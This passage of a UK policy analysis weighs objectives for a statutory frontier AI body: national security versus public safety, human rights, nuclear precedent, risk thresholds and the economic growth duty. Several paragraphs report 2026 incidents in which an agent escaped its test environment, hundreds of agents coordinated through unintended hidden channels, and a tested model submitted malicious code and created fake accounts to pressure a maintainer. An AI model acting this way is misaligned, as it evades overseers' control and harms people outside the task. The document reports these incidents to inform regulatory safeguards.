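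Courts are also more deferential on national security. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords treated what national security requires as largely a question for the executive. In *Begum* (2021), the Supreme Court similarly criticised the Court of Appeal for substituting its own assessment for the Home Secretary's. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can also consider sensitive evidence that one side never sees. A developer challenging a ban on its model might therefore have to contest test results it could not see.

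A national security objective would help the body to win cases, but it could weaken the body's position against ministers. In both *Rehman* and *Begum*, the judges deferred to a minister who answered to Parliament. They might not defer as much to a regulator's chief executive. If the body wanted to stop a release on national security grounds and the minister thought national security favoured going ahead, the minister would have the stronger claim to decide. Ministers would find it harder to claim the same authority over a technical judgement about safety.

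The two aims can also conflict. Suppose the body's testers use a model to find a flaw in widely used software. Telling the supplier, so that it can fix the flaw, is usually better for public safety. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it, and GCHQ has an internal process for choosing between those options. A body whose main objective was national security could lawfully side with the agency, whereas one that had to put public safety first would need a much stronger reason to do so.

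### Accidents and public trust

The incidents of summer 2026 were accidents in the sense that nobody intended an attack. Developers and AISI had given AI agents tasks and left them to work for hours or days. One agent escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. In another case, hundreds of agents opened unintended communication channels and coordinated through them over several days. Narayan pointed out that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, but warned of a risk to "public safety and national security" if control techniques fell behind.

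A public safety objective would cover these cases without further argument. It would also suit the measures ministers have since begun to consider. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes work on loss of control and on how operators might report near misses, meaning incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near-miss reporting works in aviation because pilots and engineers share their mistakes widely enough for others to learn from them. An organisation that classifies incidents by default is less well placed to run such a scheme.

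Ministers tend to speak of safety when they address the public. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister's "non-negotiable priority" is the safety of the British public. The speech starts with social harms, including intimate images made without consent and children's use of social media, before it turns to powerful AI systems. If an Act used "safety" that loosely, the body might spend much of its time on matters that Ofcom already handles. Limiting the objective to serious harm from frontier AI would prevent this.

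The argument from trust is plausible but harder to prove. People may well be more willing to believe a body that publishes its reasons and whose first duty is to them than one that asks them to trust secret evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks that recent incidents have damaged trust in AI. But trust would probably depend less on the wording of an Act than on whether the body published unwelcome results and whether its warnings proved right.

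A security label can also affect relations with other countries. It might make American agencies more comfortable sharing secrets with the body, but it might also make foreign developers, particularly Chinese ones, see the body as an arm of British intelligence. In September 2026 the White House used a security argument to keep models away from AISI. A British body that described its work mainly as national security would have been poorly placed to object to another government putting its own security first.

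### Do rights belong among the objectives?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights focused on different harms when it called for legislation in September 2026. Its examples include profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places. Few of these uses require a frontier model. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill that places duties on everyone in the supply chain, because current law mostly applies to the organisations that use AI and lets developers pass liability on to them.

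The committee's proposed regulator would also be a much bigger undertaking than a frontier testing body. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes a single, independent statutory body that would take complaints, monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need advance approval, while low-risk systems would face lighter rules.

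One important part of the committee's proposals applies to frontier AI. The committee would prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including any that could evade human control, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. It names artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples. The right to life already obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect people from known dangers, so a concern for rights can lead to stricter rules on loss of control than ministers have so far proposed.

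The government was due to reply by 14 November. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister on 17 November that no response had appeared. They feared that the delay reflected an approach that "systematically overlooks" human rights. The government replied on 20 November and stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, which leaves little room for the single body that the committee wants.

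The government's position has some merit. Computer Weekly reported that regulators told the committee that the Equality Act already dealt with most discrimination by AI, and that they were short of money and staff rather than powers. According to evidence to a parliamentary committee, published by UK Parliament, equality, human rights and data protection law applies whether a decision comes from AI or from an older statistical method. In a written answer from March, *Digital Technology* (Lloyd, 2026), the minister also said that the government was committed to embedding human rights protections in its approach to AI.

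But the same regulators said their powers over AI were limited to its deployment and use. None of them can test a general-purpose model before release to check, for example, whether it gives systematically worse advice to people with certain names. Other witnesses warned that the government's approach would fail to deal with harms that can spread very quickly, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. Existing law can give victims a remedy only if they discover that AI was involved and can show what it did.

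The body would have to respect rights in its own work even without a rights objective. The Human Rights Act 1998 already makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with the rights protected by the Act, and the "due regard" duty in equality law would also apply. A rights objective would add a duty to promote rights, which would be very broad for a body concerned with frontier AI. Rights can also conflict. Monitoring users' conversations for signs of weapons research may protect lives but intrude on privacy, and an instruction to protect "human rights" would not settle which should prevail.

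So rights probably don't belong in the main objective of a frontier AI body. Its expertise would be better used if it had the function of testing for discrimination when an equality or data protection regulator asks, and of passing on what it finds. That would restore part of AISI's 2023 remit without asking its staff to decide what counts as unlawful discrimination. If Parliament created the general AI regulator that the committee recommends, that regulator's objectives would need to include rights, because most of its work would concern decisions about individuals.

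### Safety and security at the nuclear regulator

Britain already has a regulator that deals with both safety and security. The Energy Act 2013 established the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as a statutory body, and it began work in that form in April 2014. Its five purposes are:

- nuclear safety, which means protecting people from harm from ionising radiation from nuclear sites;
- the health and safety of people at those sites in other respects;
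- nuclear security, which covers civil nuclear premises, nuclear material and sensitive information;
- nuclear safeguards, the checks that civil material does not go into weapons;
- the safe and secure transport of radioactive material.

The Act does not rank the ONR's purposes. The ONR must do whatever it considers appropriate for them, so it has to settle any conflicts itself. For example, a door that people need to open quickly in a fire may also have to keep out a saboteur. The ONR can consider both requirements together, whereas two separate regulators might each demand a change that made the other's job harder.

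Safety and security also overlap in AI laboratories. Good containment can stop a thief from copying a model and stop the model from reaching the internet. Detailed logs help investigators understand both intrusions and accidents. One inspectorate could assess all this more efficiently than two, and developers would have only one set of demands to meet.

But nuclear security in the Energy Act is much narrower than national security. It means protecting particular places, materials and information from theft and sabotage. The ONR does not have to decide what would serve Britain's strategic interests, and the Ministry of Defence is responsible for the security of the nuclear weapons programme. The ONR is therefore a good precedent for giving an AI body a duty to secure models and laboratories, but a weak one for telling that body to pursue national security in general.

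The comparison has other limits. Nuclear operators need a licence to run a site in Britain, whereas most frontier developers train their models abroad. A nuclear operator also keeps its hazard on a guarded site, while an AI company sells access to its model to millions of people, some of whom will misuse it. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot get them back. Scientists can measure a dose of radiation and estimate the harm it does, but they have no comparable unit for a model's ability to deceive its operators.

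The ONR's independence is also limited, since ministers can direct it in some circumstances. Even in routine work, the government draws on secret intelligence to tell the industry what kinds of attacker to plan for, and the ONR then judges whether each operator's defences are good enough. A frontier AI body could work in the same way, with ministers supplying the threat assessment and the body deciding whether a developer's safeguards were adequate against that threat.

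### Who should decide what harm is unacceptable?

If the objective is to prevent "unacceptable" or "serious" harm, somebody must decide which harms count. In nuclear safety, an expert regulator proposed the thresholds, and Parliament did not write them into an Act. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. It suggested that no member of the public should face an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 from a large industrial plant, and that an annual risk of 1 in a million was broadly acceptable.

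Nobody could produce equally reliable risk estimates for frontier AI. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of thousands of pumps, but they have no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control. If the body had to decide by itself what level of risk is tolerable, it would be making a political choice with little scientific evidence to support it.

"Guardrails for growth" would leave such choices to the government. Rijo reports that the human rights committee would instead put broad principles and some prohibitions in the Act, consult the public on the exact list, and leave detail to codes of practice, which are easier to update.

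These approaches can be combined. Parliament could specify which kinds of harm count and how severe they must be, for example many deaths or the prolonged loss of an essential service. Ministers could turn those criteria into thresholds through regulations that both Houses must approve. The body would then decide whether a particular model crossed a threshold and publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could. The thresholds should apply to all models of a given type, because a minister who could set one for a single model would in practice be making the body's decision.

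This would still be a big change for AISI. Its founding paper ruled out labelling any system "safe" and left responsibility for release decisions elsewhere. An institute that only tests models can just report that one has become better at helping an amateur to make a pathogen, whereas a regulator also has to decide how much help is too much.

### People abroad and the body's own tests

In 2023 AISI's mission covered humanity as well as the United Kingdom. Ministers now speak mostly of the British public. If an Act referred only to "the public", people could dispute whether the body could delay a model whose main victims were likely to be overseas, especially if the delay imposed costs on British firms.

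A national security objective could cover some threats to other countries, although it sounds more insular than a safety objective. In *Rehman*, the Home Secretary wanted to deport a man for alleged links to militants whose targets were in the Indian subcontinent. The judges accepted that helping other states against terrorism could promote Britain's own security. A safety objective could reach further if the Act expressly covered people outside the United Kingdom. Parliament has good practical reasons to include them, because a pathogen or a self-copying AI agent would not stop at the border, and Britain wants other countries' institutes to share their findings. Parliament could do this without giving the body powers to enforce British law abroad.

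The Act should also cover harm from the body's own work. In July 2026 AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI stopped all relevant activity when it detected the incident, and published the results of its investigation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). It found that no harm had resulted.

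Narayan told MPs that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, including AISI's. AISI is now tightening its limits on internet access, strengthening the isolation of models under test and monitoring evaluations as they happen. These changes are sensible, but no statute requires AISI to keep them.

Whether a founding Act would cover the body's own work depends on its wording. If the objective were to ensure that developers protected the public, it would not cover the body's own laboratory. If the body had to protect the public from serious harm whenever it exercised its functions, the duty would apply to its tests as well. The duty should still allow dangerous experiments, since testers may have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but the body would have to contain them properly and be able to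 justify the risk. The Act could also require the body to report its own incidents to an outside investigator, on the same terms as a developer.

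## What does the growth duty require, and would it reach the body?

The growth duty requires regulators to consider economic growth when they carry out certain functions. It would apply to a frontier AI body only if a minister named the body's functions in an order and both Houses of Parliament approved the order. Ministers could do this for a body that sets standards, demands access to models or stops releases. If the body only tested models and published what it found, most of its work would probably fall outside the duty.

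Ministers have promised a bill that would strengthen the duty and let them tell each regulator what growth means in its field. There is no sign of the bill yet.

### The duty and its guidance

Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* requires anyone exercising a regulatory function it covers to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In doing so, they must, in particular, consider how important it is for growth that they act only when needed and keep their action proportionate.

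A regulator has to consider need and proportionality, but section 108 does not itself forbid disproportionate action. Ministers have sometimes described the duty more strictly. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government Response to: Smarter Regulation* (2024) states that regulators must use their functions to ensure that "regulatory action is taken only when it is needed". A developer's lawyers would prefer that version, but a court would apply the words of the Act.

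Suppose the duty covered the body, and an official wanted to delay a model because tests showed that it could help a beginner make a pathogen. The official would have to ask whether the developer's safeguards already dealt with the risk, whether a narrower measure, such as blocking some answers about virology, would be enough, and how much a delay would harm the developer, its customers and the wider economy. The official could still order the delay. The Department for Business and Trade accepts that other duties may take precedence over growth, and leaves regulators to balance them. But it considers that the duty applies to individual decisions as well as to strategy, so the body could not consider growth only in its annual business plan.

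Section 110 lets a minister issue guidance on the duty, and regulators must have regard to the guidance too. The minister has to consult on a draft and get both Houses to approve it. Parliament approved the current version on 23 April 2024, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Smarter regulation* (2024). It defines growth as "sustainable economic growth", meaning growth that does not undermine future growth. It also lists seven drivers of growth:

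- innovation;
- infrastructure and investment;
- competition;
- skills;
- efficiency and productivity;
- trade;
- environmental sustainability.

Some consultation respondents wanted the guidance's list of growth drivers to include health and safety, and risk management. Ministers did not change the list but said that regulators could take other factors into account. A frontier AI body could therefore treat public trust as a driver of growth, although nothing in the guidance would prompt it to. Most of the 54 responses came from the regulated side, with 32 from businesses, business groups and utility companies. Three came from environmental organisations and one from a charity.

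### Which of the body's functions would count?

Section 111 defines a regulatory function in two limbs. The first covers imposing requirements, restrictions or conditions on an activity, setting standards for it or giving guidance about it, if the function comes from an Act or from regulations made under one. The second covers securing compliance with statutory rules, standards or guidance, or enforcing them. Providing goods or services counts as an activity, so selling access to a model would too.

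No court has applied this definition to an AI body. The table is an inference from the wording.

| What the body might do | A regulatory function? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model with the developer's consent | Probably not | The developer is under no obligation, and there is no legal rule to check |
| Publish test results | Probably not | A report of findings requires nothing, though advice to developers might count as guidance |
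| Issue guidance or technical standards under its Act | Yes | The definition mentions both |
| Demand a model or documents by legal notice | Very likely | A notice imposes a requirement |
| Test whether a developer has met a legal standard | Very likely | The test helps to secure compliance |
| Delay or ban a release | Yes | This is a restriction |
| Prosecute a developer | No | The Act excludes criminal proceedings |

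The same laboratory test could therefore count in one setting and not in another, even if the staff, equipment and results were the same. If AISI tests a model to find out what the model can do, it is doing research. If a statute forbids the release of models that give serious help with biological weapons, and the body runs an identical test to check whether a developer has complied, the test looks like part of enforcement.

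Guidance is the other awkward case, because the definition does not require it to be binding. A purely scientific institute with a statutory function of advising developers on safeguards could come within the first limb even if developers were free to ignore the advice. Calling the organisation an institute, or writing into its Act that it "is not a regulator", might not keep it outside the definition.

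AISI has no statutory functions today, so the first limb cannot apply to it. The second limb might, because the rules have to come from an Act but the function of checking compliance with them apparently does not. If Parliament passes the new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and ministers then ask AISI to check whether AI companies comply with rules made under it, AISI could be exercising a regulatory function before it has a founding statute. A minister would still have to name that function in an order before the growth duty applied.

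Keeping the body inside government would not in itself exempt it from the growth duty, because the definition expressly includes functions of the Crown. Officials list parts of government, such as HM Revenue & Customs and the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, among the organisations they think the duty covers.

### How ministers could bring the body in

Section 109 allows "a Minister of the Crown" to make the order, so a business minister could propose to include the body even if the Cabinet Office sponsored it. The minister must consult the body and anyone else the minister thinks appropriate, then put a draft order to both Houses. An order cannot cover functions in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland so far as they concern devolved matters.

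In 2017 the government made the first order applying the growth duty, and by early 2024 the duty covered more than 50 regulators. The Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty* records that ministers extended it to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat on 21 May 2024. All three are economic regulators that already had detailed duties, and ministers could add this one without a new Act. The last stage took six months from the launch of the consultation on revised guidance on 22 November 2023, and bringing an AI body under the duty might take about as long.

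Ministers can also apply the growth duty to only some of a regulator's functions. In 2024 they left out the competition powers that Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat share with the Competition and Markets Authority. For an AI body, an order could cover technical standards but leave out testing, publication and decisions to stop a release.

In practice, it has become hard to tell which regulators the growth duty covers. The National Audit Office contacted 62 regulators that the department believed were in scope. Ten replied that they were not, and one no longer existed. The department agreed with two of the ten, which left eight disputes unresolved. The confusion arises partly because governments have abolished some regulators or moved their functions since 2017, while the order still refers to the old arrangements. If Parliament gave an AI body a function that the order already covers, the body might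 also acquire the growth duty without anyone having decided that it should.

### How Parliament could keep it out

Either House could refuse to approve an order, but members can normally only accept or reject it as a whole, and governments rarely lose such votes. Settling the matter in the founding Act would be safer. Section 109 already lists functions that an order may not specify, and Parliament could add some or all of the body's functions to that list.

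Parliament has also legislated on growth for particular regulators. The two main financial regulators are outside the growth duty because their own legislation gives them a secondary objective on growth. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added growth and innovation to an existing growth duty for the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, according to Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*. The change led to a debate and amendments in the Lords, where some peers feared that it would weaken the protection of individuals. Peers would probably raise the same objection to a growth duty for an AI body.

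### Has the duty made any difference?

Regulators believe that it has changed how they work. The National Audit Office surveyed them in July and August 2025 and received 56 responses. Forty of them, or 71%, had done something differently because of the duty. Among those 40:

- 60% had discussed the duty at board meetings;
- 38% had changed their governance;
- 35% had changed their criteria for decisions or their internal reporting;
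- 33% had begun to report publicly on the duty.

Changing regulatory decisions was one of the answers regulators gave least often. A growth duty seems to affect what boards discuss more than what regulators decide, although a change of criteria could alter many later decisions. The answers are the regulators' own accounts, and the auditors did not check whether the changes had worked.

Ofgem said that the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up a further £28 billion of investment in the electricity transmission network. The Information Commissioner's Office launched an online tool that 6,000 businesses have used to write privacy notices. Both regulators helped businesses to build something or comply with the law, and neither example involved lowering safety standards. An AI body could similarly publish free testing tools or tell developers early what evidence it wanted. AISI has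 already released one such tool, Inspect, without a growth duty.

Nobody knows whether the duty has increased growth. The department has no definitive list of the regulators in scope and does not require them to report. When it asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 regulators responded. The auditors could not conclude that the duty had made a material difference because the government does "not have the data". Better records would help, but it would still be hard to separate the duty's effect from everything else that affects investment.

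Parliament did try to get such records through the Enterprise Act 2016, which added section 110A to the Deregulation Act. The section would require regulators to report every year on the effect of the growth duty and businesses' views of it, but no government has brought it into force. Ministers preferred a voluntary reporting framework, and in 2024 they said they had no plans to use the statutory one.

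The National Audit Office also looked at the wider Regulation Action Plan of March 2025, in which ministers asked regulators to be less risk-averse. It found that the Treasury and the business department had not asked other departments to state how much risk they would accept. The trade-off is fairly clear in mortgage lending, where looser rules help more people buy homes but lead to more repossessions. An instruction to an AI body to take more risk would be meaningless unless ministers said which risks they meant, and few ministers would want to say publicly how many cyber attacks on hospitals they would accept.

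MPs on the Public Accounts Committee were also critical, finding in June 2026 that the two departments lacked a "robust plan" to cut the cost of regulation to business, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform, MPs warn* (2026). The criticism concerns the government's target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year, by the end of the Parliament. This target could affect an AI body even if the growth duty did not. It is a net figure, so the cost of preparing safety reports for a new regulator would presumably count against it, giving ministers a reason to keep the reports short.

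### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The government first announced a stronger growth duty on 21 October 2025, along with a public dashboard of regulators' performance and more independent reviews, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The government announces stronger duty for regulators to prioritise growth* (2025) reports. Luke Murphy, a Labour backbencher, had already proposed going further with a short bill to make economic growth an objective of certain regulators, but it lapsed at the end of the session, according to Parallel Parliament's *Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill 2024-26*. The government's own Regulating for Growth Bill appeared in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026.

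The bill does not appear to have reached Parliament. In July the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) still called it "upcoming". On 7 September the chancellor, John Healey, promised that some of the new powers would be ready to use in 2027, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) said the bill would deliver them. The *Deregulation Act 2015*, as it stood on 26 August 2026, still contained only the duty to have regard. Because there is no bill text to quote, everything that follows depends on ministers' descriptions.

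The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) set out four elements, the first of which is a stronger growth duty. Ministers want the duty to give growth more weight in decisions without weakening regulators' "core objectives". It would apply to a list of leading regulators, including Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive. The notes say these regulators would get a mandate to "prioritise growth", but elsewhere say that regulators "must continue to prioritise their core duties", and a regulator cannot put both first when they conflict. Two months later ministers described the duty as one to "actively support" growth, which sounds stronger than having regard to it and might amount to a secondary objective. The duty's effect would depend largely on whether the drafters gave core duties express priority, as Parliament did for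 air traffic safety.

Carr doubts that a stronger duty would change many decisions, because most of the regulators Carr knows already do as much for growth as their other duties and budgets allow. But Carr accepts that the duty might make some of them less cautious.

The second element is a power for ministers to issue statutory steers, which would "define what growth means in different regulatory contexts" and replace the general guidance. The steers would address a complaint by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee. Its report, published on the day of the King's Speech, found it unclear what supporting growth meant for individual regulators, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*. The committee wanted sponsor departments to explain how growth fitted alongside duties such as safety.

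A steer could have a large effect on an AI body. If the minister defined growth as the number of models that companies launch in Britain, the body would be under pressure to approve releases quickly. If the minister defined it as the use of AI by hospitals and small firms, the body might put more effort into making models reliable. Today's guidance needs the approval of both Houses, but the government has not said whether steers would. Carr points out that it is also unclear whether ministers could use them on subjects other than growth. Malcolm Dowden, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects the ministerial powers to be particularly controversial in the Lords because of their effect on regulators' independence.

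The third element is a set of reporting requirements, but there is no detail yet on what regulators would have to measure. An AI body could easily count the days it took to review a model. If it had no comparable measure of the harm it prevented, its annual report would make careful reviews look like delays.

The last element is a power to create sandboxes, which are controlled trials in which businesses can test products under relaxed rules. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) explains that ministers could temporarily change or disapply legislation for approved businesses and make the change permanent if the trial went well. One planned use is an AI Growth Lab for products that existing rules hold back. The government promises strict safeguards, including for consumers, workers and human rights. Carr welcomes the idea and calls it potentially "the mother of all Henry VIII powers".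 Henry VIII powers let ministers amend Acts without passing a new one. Figueiredo (2026) reports for the news service MLex that others worry about weaker safeguards and less scrutiny by Parliament.

The planned trials seem to concern uses of AI in fields such as medicine and professional services, and a frontier AI body would have little to do with most of them. But a power to suspend legislation might extend to the body's own Act unless Parliament excluded that Act. The King's Speech contained no AI bill, which Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) calls a conspicuous absence. So the government's programme for the session included a way to relax rules for AI products but no new rules for the companies that build frontier models.

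Whether the stronger duty would apply to a frontier AI body depends on who can add to the list of regulators. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, which suggests that ministers would not exempt a body just because its main purpose was safety. A clause in the founding Act that excluded only section 108 might fail if the new duty were in another section or Act. Parliament would need to exclude any general duty to promote growth, and a later Parliament could still reverse that exclusion.

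### The case for including the body

Regulators have weak incentives to limit the costs they impose. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) argues that governments face constant pressure to regulate, while the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services and do not appear in departments' budgets. Rules that may each look reasonable can still become excessive in total. An AI body would be especially prone to overregulating because its staff would get the blame if they allowed a dangerous model, but hardly anyone would notice the useful products that never appeared because of a delay.

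The UK government (2025) cites a survey in which 47% of businesses said in 2024 that regulation was an obstacle to their success, up from 45% two years earlier. Kingman and Vadera cite figures showing that the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. Frontier developers are not small, but many small firms build products on their models and would lose sales if a release were late. The government also says that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders are considering moving abroad because of regulatory complexity and a shortage of capital. That figure is less useful because it combines two causes, and an AI body could do little about the shortage of capital.

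The duty might also improve the body's decisions. An official who has to ask whether action is necessary and proportionate may find a less burdensome way to deal with a risk, such as a limit on one capability or an initial release to fewer users.

Growth does not always favour a faster release. "Guardrails for growth" argues that adoption depends on trust, and the guidance's definition of sustainable growth allows for that argument. If a badly tested model caused a disaster, businesses and the public might avoid much safer products for years. The body could therefore cite the growth duty as a reason to stop such a model's release. The Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority already work under the duty and have not given up on safety.

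### The case for leaving it out

When officials weigh growth against the risk of a rare disaster, the cost to growth is much easier to estimate. Suppose a month's delay to a model would cost the economy £50 million, and the disaster it might prevent would cost £100 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than one in 2,000. The developer could supply a detailed estimate of the cost of delay, but nobody can at present measure such a small change in the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. An honest official might therefore give too much weight to the cost of delay because it was the only number available.

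Timing makes this worse, because the costs of safety rules often come early and fall on companies that can complain about them, while the benefits come later and go to people who may never know about them. The National Audit Office cites changes to energy efficiency rules that would cost business £4 billion over ten years and bring social benefits of £4.5 billion over seventy years. With AI, a successful intervention might produce no visible event. The test of whether action is "needed" is also hard to meet before the first accident of a given kind.

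A growth duty would pose a different and more serious risk to the body's findings. How much a model helps with a cyber attack is a question of fact, whatever the answer does to a company's share price. Although the duty would not allow anyone to falsify a result, it could give people a respectable reason to test something else, soften a summary or delay publication until after a product launch. If outsiders suspected this, they would also trust the body's reassuring findings less, making those findings less valuable to the developers who had earned them.

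The duty is weak in court, as the Inclusion Housing case showed, but most pressure on a regulator never reaches court. Dowden points to a suggestion in the government's 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan that ministers might transfer functions away from a regulator that was too averse to risk. The head of a new AI body would have reason to take that possibility seriously even if nobody sued.

*Fair rules fair growth*, by Roche, Clay and colleagues, proposes rewriting the growth duty for all regulators as a "Fair Growth Duty" that would also promote opportunity, better health, safer streets and net zero. That might suit a regulator with a broad social role, but it would do little for a frontier AI body. The body would have several more aims to balance and still no way of comparing any of them with a small chance of catastrophe.

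The arguments for restraint are mostly arguments for proportionality, which Parliament could require in the founding Act without mentioning growth. The body would then have to choose the least burdensome measure that dealt with a serious risk, without having to decide how much risk the public should bear for the sake of the economy. If ministers still wanted the growth duty to apply, they could confine it to guidance and technical standards, where the body would have time to consult companies and mistakes would be easier to correct. The duty should not cover testing or the publication of results.

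## What happened when one body had to protect the public and promote an industry?

Governments have repeatedly asked one organisation both to protect people from an industry and to help it grow. In food, nuclear power and aviation, they later separated the two jobs or ranked them. Official inquiries blamed the double role for some of the failures, though usually less than politicians did. British financial regulation has moved in the opposite direction, with its two main regulators having a secondary growth objective since 2023.

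For a body that tests AI models, the most useful parts of this history are those where officials delayed or softened what they told the public because they worried about an industry. An organisation could do the same even if it had no power to license anyone.

### Growth as a secondary objective in finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must protect consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and promote competition. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, must promote the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave both regulators the further aim of facilitating the British economy's growth in the medium to long term and its international competitiveness, particularly that of the financial sector, "subject to aligning with relevant international standards".

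Because the PRA's competitiveness objective is secondary, the PRA could not relax a capital rule to attract foreign business if that would make banks unsafe. But if two rules would make banks about equally safe, the PRA should choose the one that does more for competitiveness.

International standards set a second limit. In 2026 Baroness Noakes and two other peers proposed an amendment to replace "aligning with" those standards with "consideration of" them. The government refused. The minister argued that high standards helped attract firms to London, according to Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

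Parliament had tried a weaker version before. The Financial Services Authority, which regulated the sector until 2013, had to have regard to the desirability of keeping Britain competitive. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury argued that too much concern for competitiveness had encouraged "light touch" supervision. Parliament dropped the duty when it replaced the authority with the FCA and the PRA.

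The authority's own 2011 report on the collapse of RBS put more weight on other causes: poor decisions by the bank's managers and board, international capital rules that were far too lax, and a supervision team that was too small. It also described sustained political pressure on the authority to regulate firms lightly and consider London's position. Ministers had applied much of that pressure in speeches, which they can still make after a duty is removed from an Act.

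Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, thinks Parliament has forgotten the lesson. She told the Lords in March 2026 that people involved in the crash, and in rigging the Libor interest rate, had wanted above all to beat foreign competitors and make higher profits. She said those motives "look very much like" the new objective (Parallel Parliament, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because the new objective is secondary, while the bankers had no main objective that ranked above profit.

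The regulators have changed some rules. In July 2024 the FCA completed the largest overhaul of the stock market listing rules in about three decades. Listed companies no longer need a shareholder vote before many large deals, and founders can more easily keep control through shares with extra votes. The FCA acknowledged that investors would face more risk. In October 2025 the PRA halved the time the most senior bankers must wait to receive a bonus in full, from eight years to four. The delay lets a bank withhold the money if the banker's decisions turn out badly.

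It is hard to know how much of this the objective caused. Brexit had given the regulators new freedom to rewrite rules, a government review had recommended many of the listing changes in 2021, and ministers were pressing for growth throughout. Still, in both changes the regulators accepted some extra risk to investors or banks in the hope of improving competitiveness. A secondary objective can therefore influence how much protection a regulator provides, even if it cannot override the duty to provide it.

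*Growing pains* (2025), a report by the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee, was the main parliamentary assessment. The committee wanted faster and clearer decisions, better evidence on the cost of compliance, and a less risk-averse culture at both regulators. It was not satisfied with the Treasury's reply and issued a formal response in October 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth* (2025).

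The committee had also struggled to work out what the objective meant. Lord Vaux told the March debate that growth in the financial industry adds directly to GDP because the industry is so large, but that the link between financial regulation and growth elsewhere is much less clear. He welcomed a new concierge service for foreign investors and said he would look for "real metrics" on its effectiveness, according to Parallel Parliament. An AI body would find it just as hard to show that its work had helped the wider economy.

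### What the 2026 bill would change

The Financial Services and Markets Bill started in the Lords and had reached committee stage in the Commons by late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The government's version kept the wording of the growth objective but changed the duties around it.

The 2023 Act required the regulators to report on the growth objective only for a limited period, but the bill would make them do so every year. The bill would also abolish the Payment Systems Regulator and transfer its functions to the FCA. The growth objective would apply to the FCA's general functions in payments.

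Clause 17 drew more criticism when peers debated it in June. The FCA and the PRA must currently have regard to a list of regulatory principles in everything they do, including proportionality, the desirability of sustainable growth, and the government's climate and environmental targets. Under the bill, the regulators would only have to discuss these principles in strategies they write every five years, which Noakes called "a shockingly bad decision" in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*.

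Part of Noakes's objection was practical. The regulators currently have to show the Financial Services Regulation Committee, which she chairs, how they have considered the principles whenever they notify it of a consultation. The committee warned that losing this requirement would effectively eliminate its framework for holding them to account, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes letter on the Financial Services and Markets* (2026). Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat, objected that nobody could tell from the bill or its explanatory notes that climate and sustainable growth were among the deletions, as Westminster Brief records.

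A minister could make similar changes to an AI body. If Parliament gave the body a safety objective, an innovation objective and a list of principles, a later bill could require annual reports on innovation and move the principles into a strategy published only occasionally. The objectives would keep their order of priority, but MPs would hear much more about innovation.

The bill's most concrete help for firms is a set of shorter deadlines. Linklaters' *Parliament introduces new bill to reform parts of UK financial services regulation* explains that regulators would have four months instead of six to decide a complete application from a new firm, and two months instead of three to approve a senior manager. In a survey that one peer cited, nearly nine in ten firms in the London insurance market said that delays in approving senior managers seriously harmed their operations. Shorter deadlines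 address that complaint directly, and are much easier to enforce than an objective to facilitate growth.

A deadline is also weaker if regulators can "stop the clock" while they wait for information, and firms complained to peers that the FCA did this repeatedly. Conservative peers wanted to allow only one pause per application. That rule could be dangerous for a frontier model, because a test may reveal an unexpected ability that the testers need to investigate. A developer could also benefit from answering slowly.

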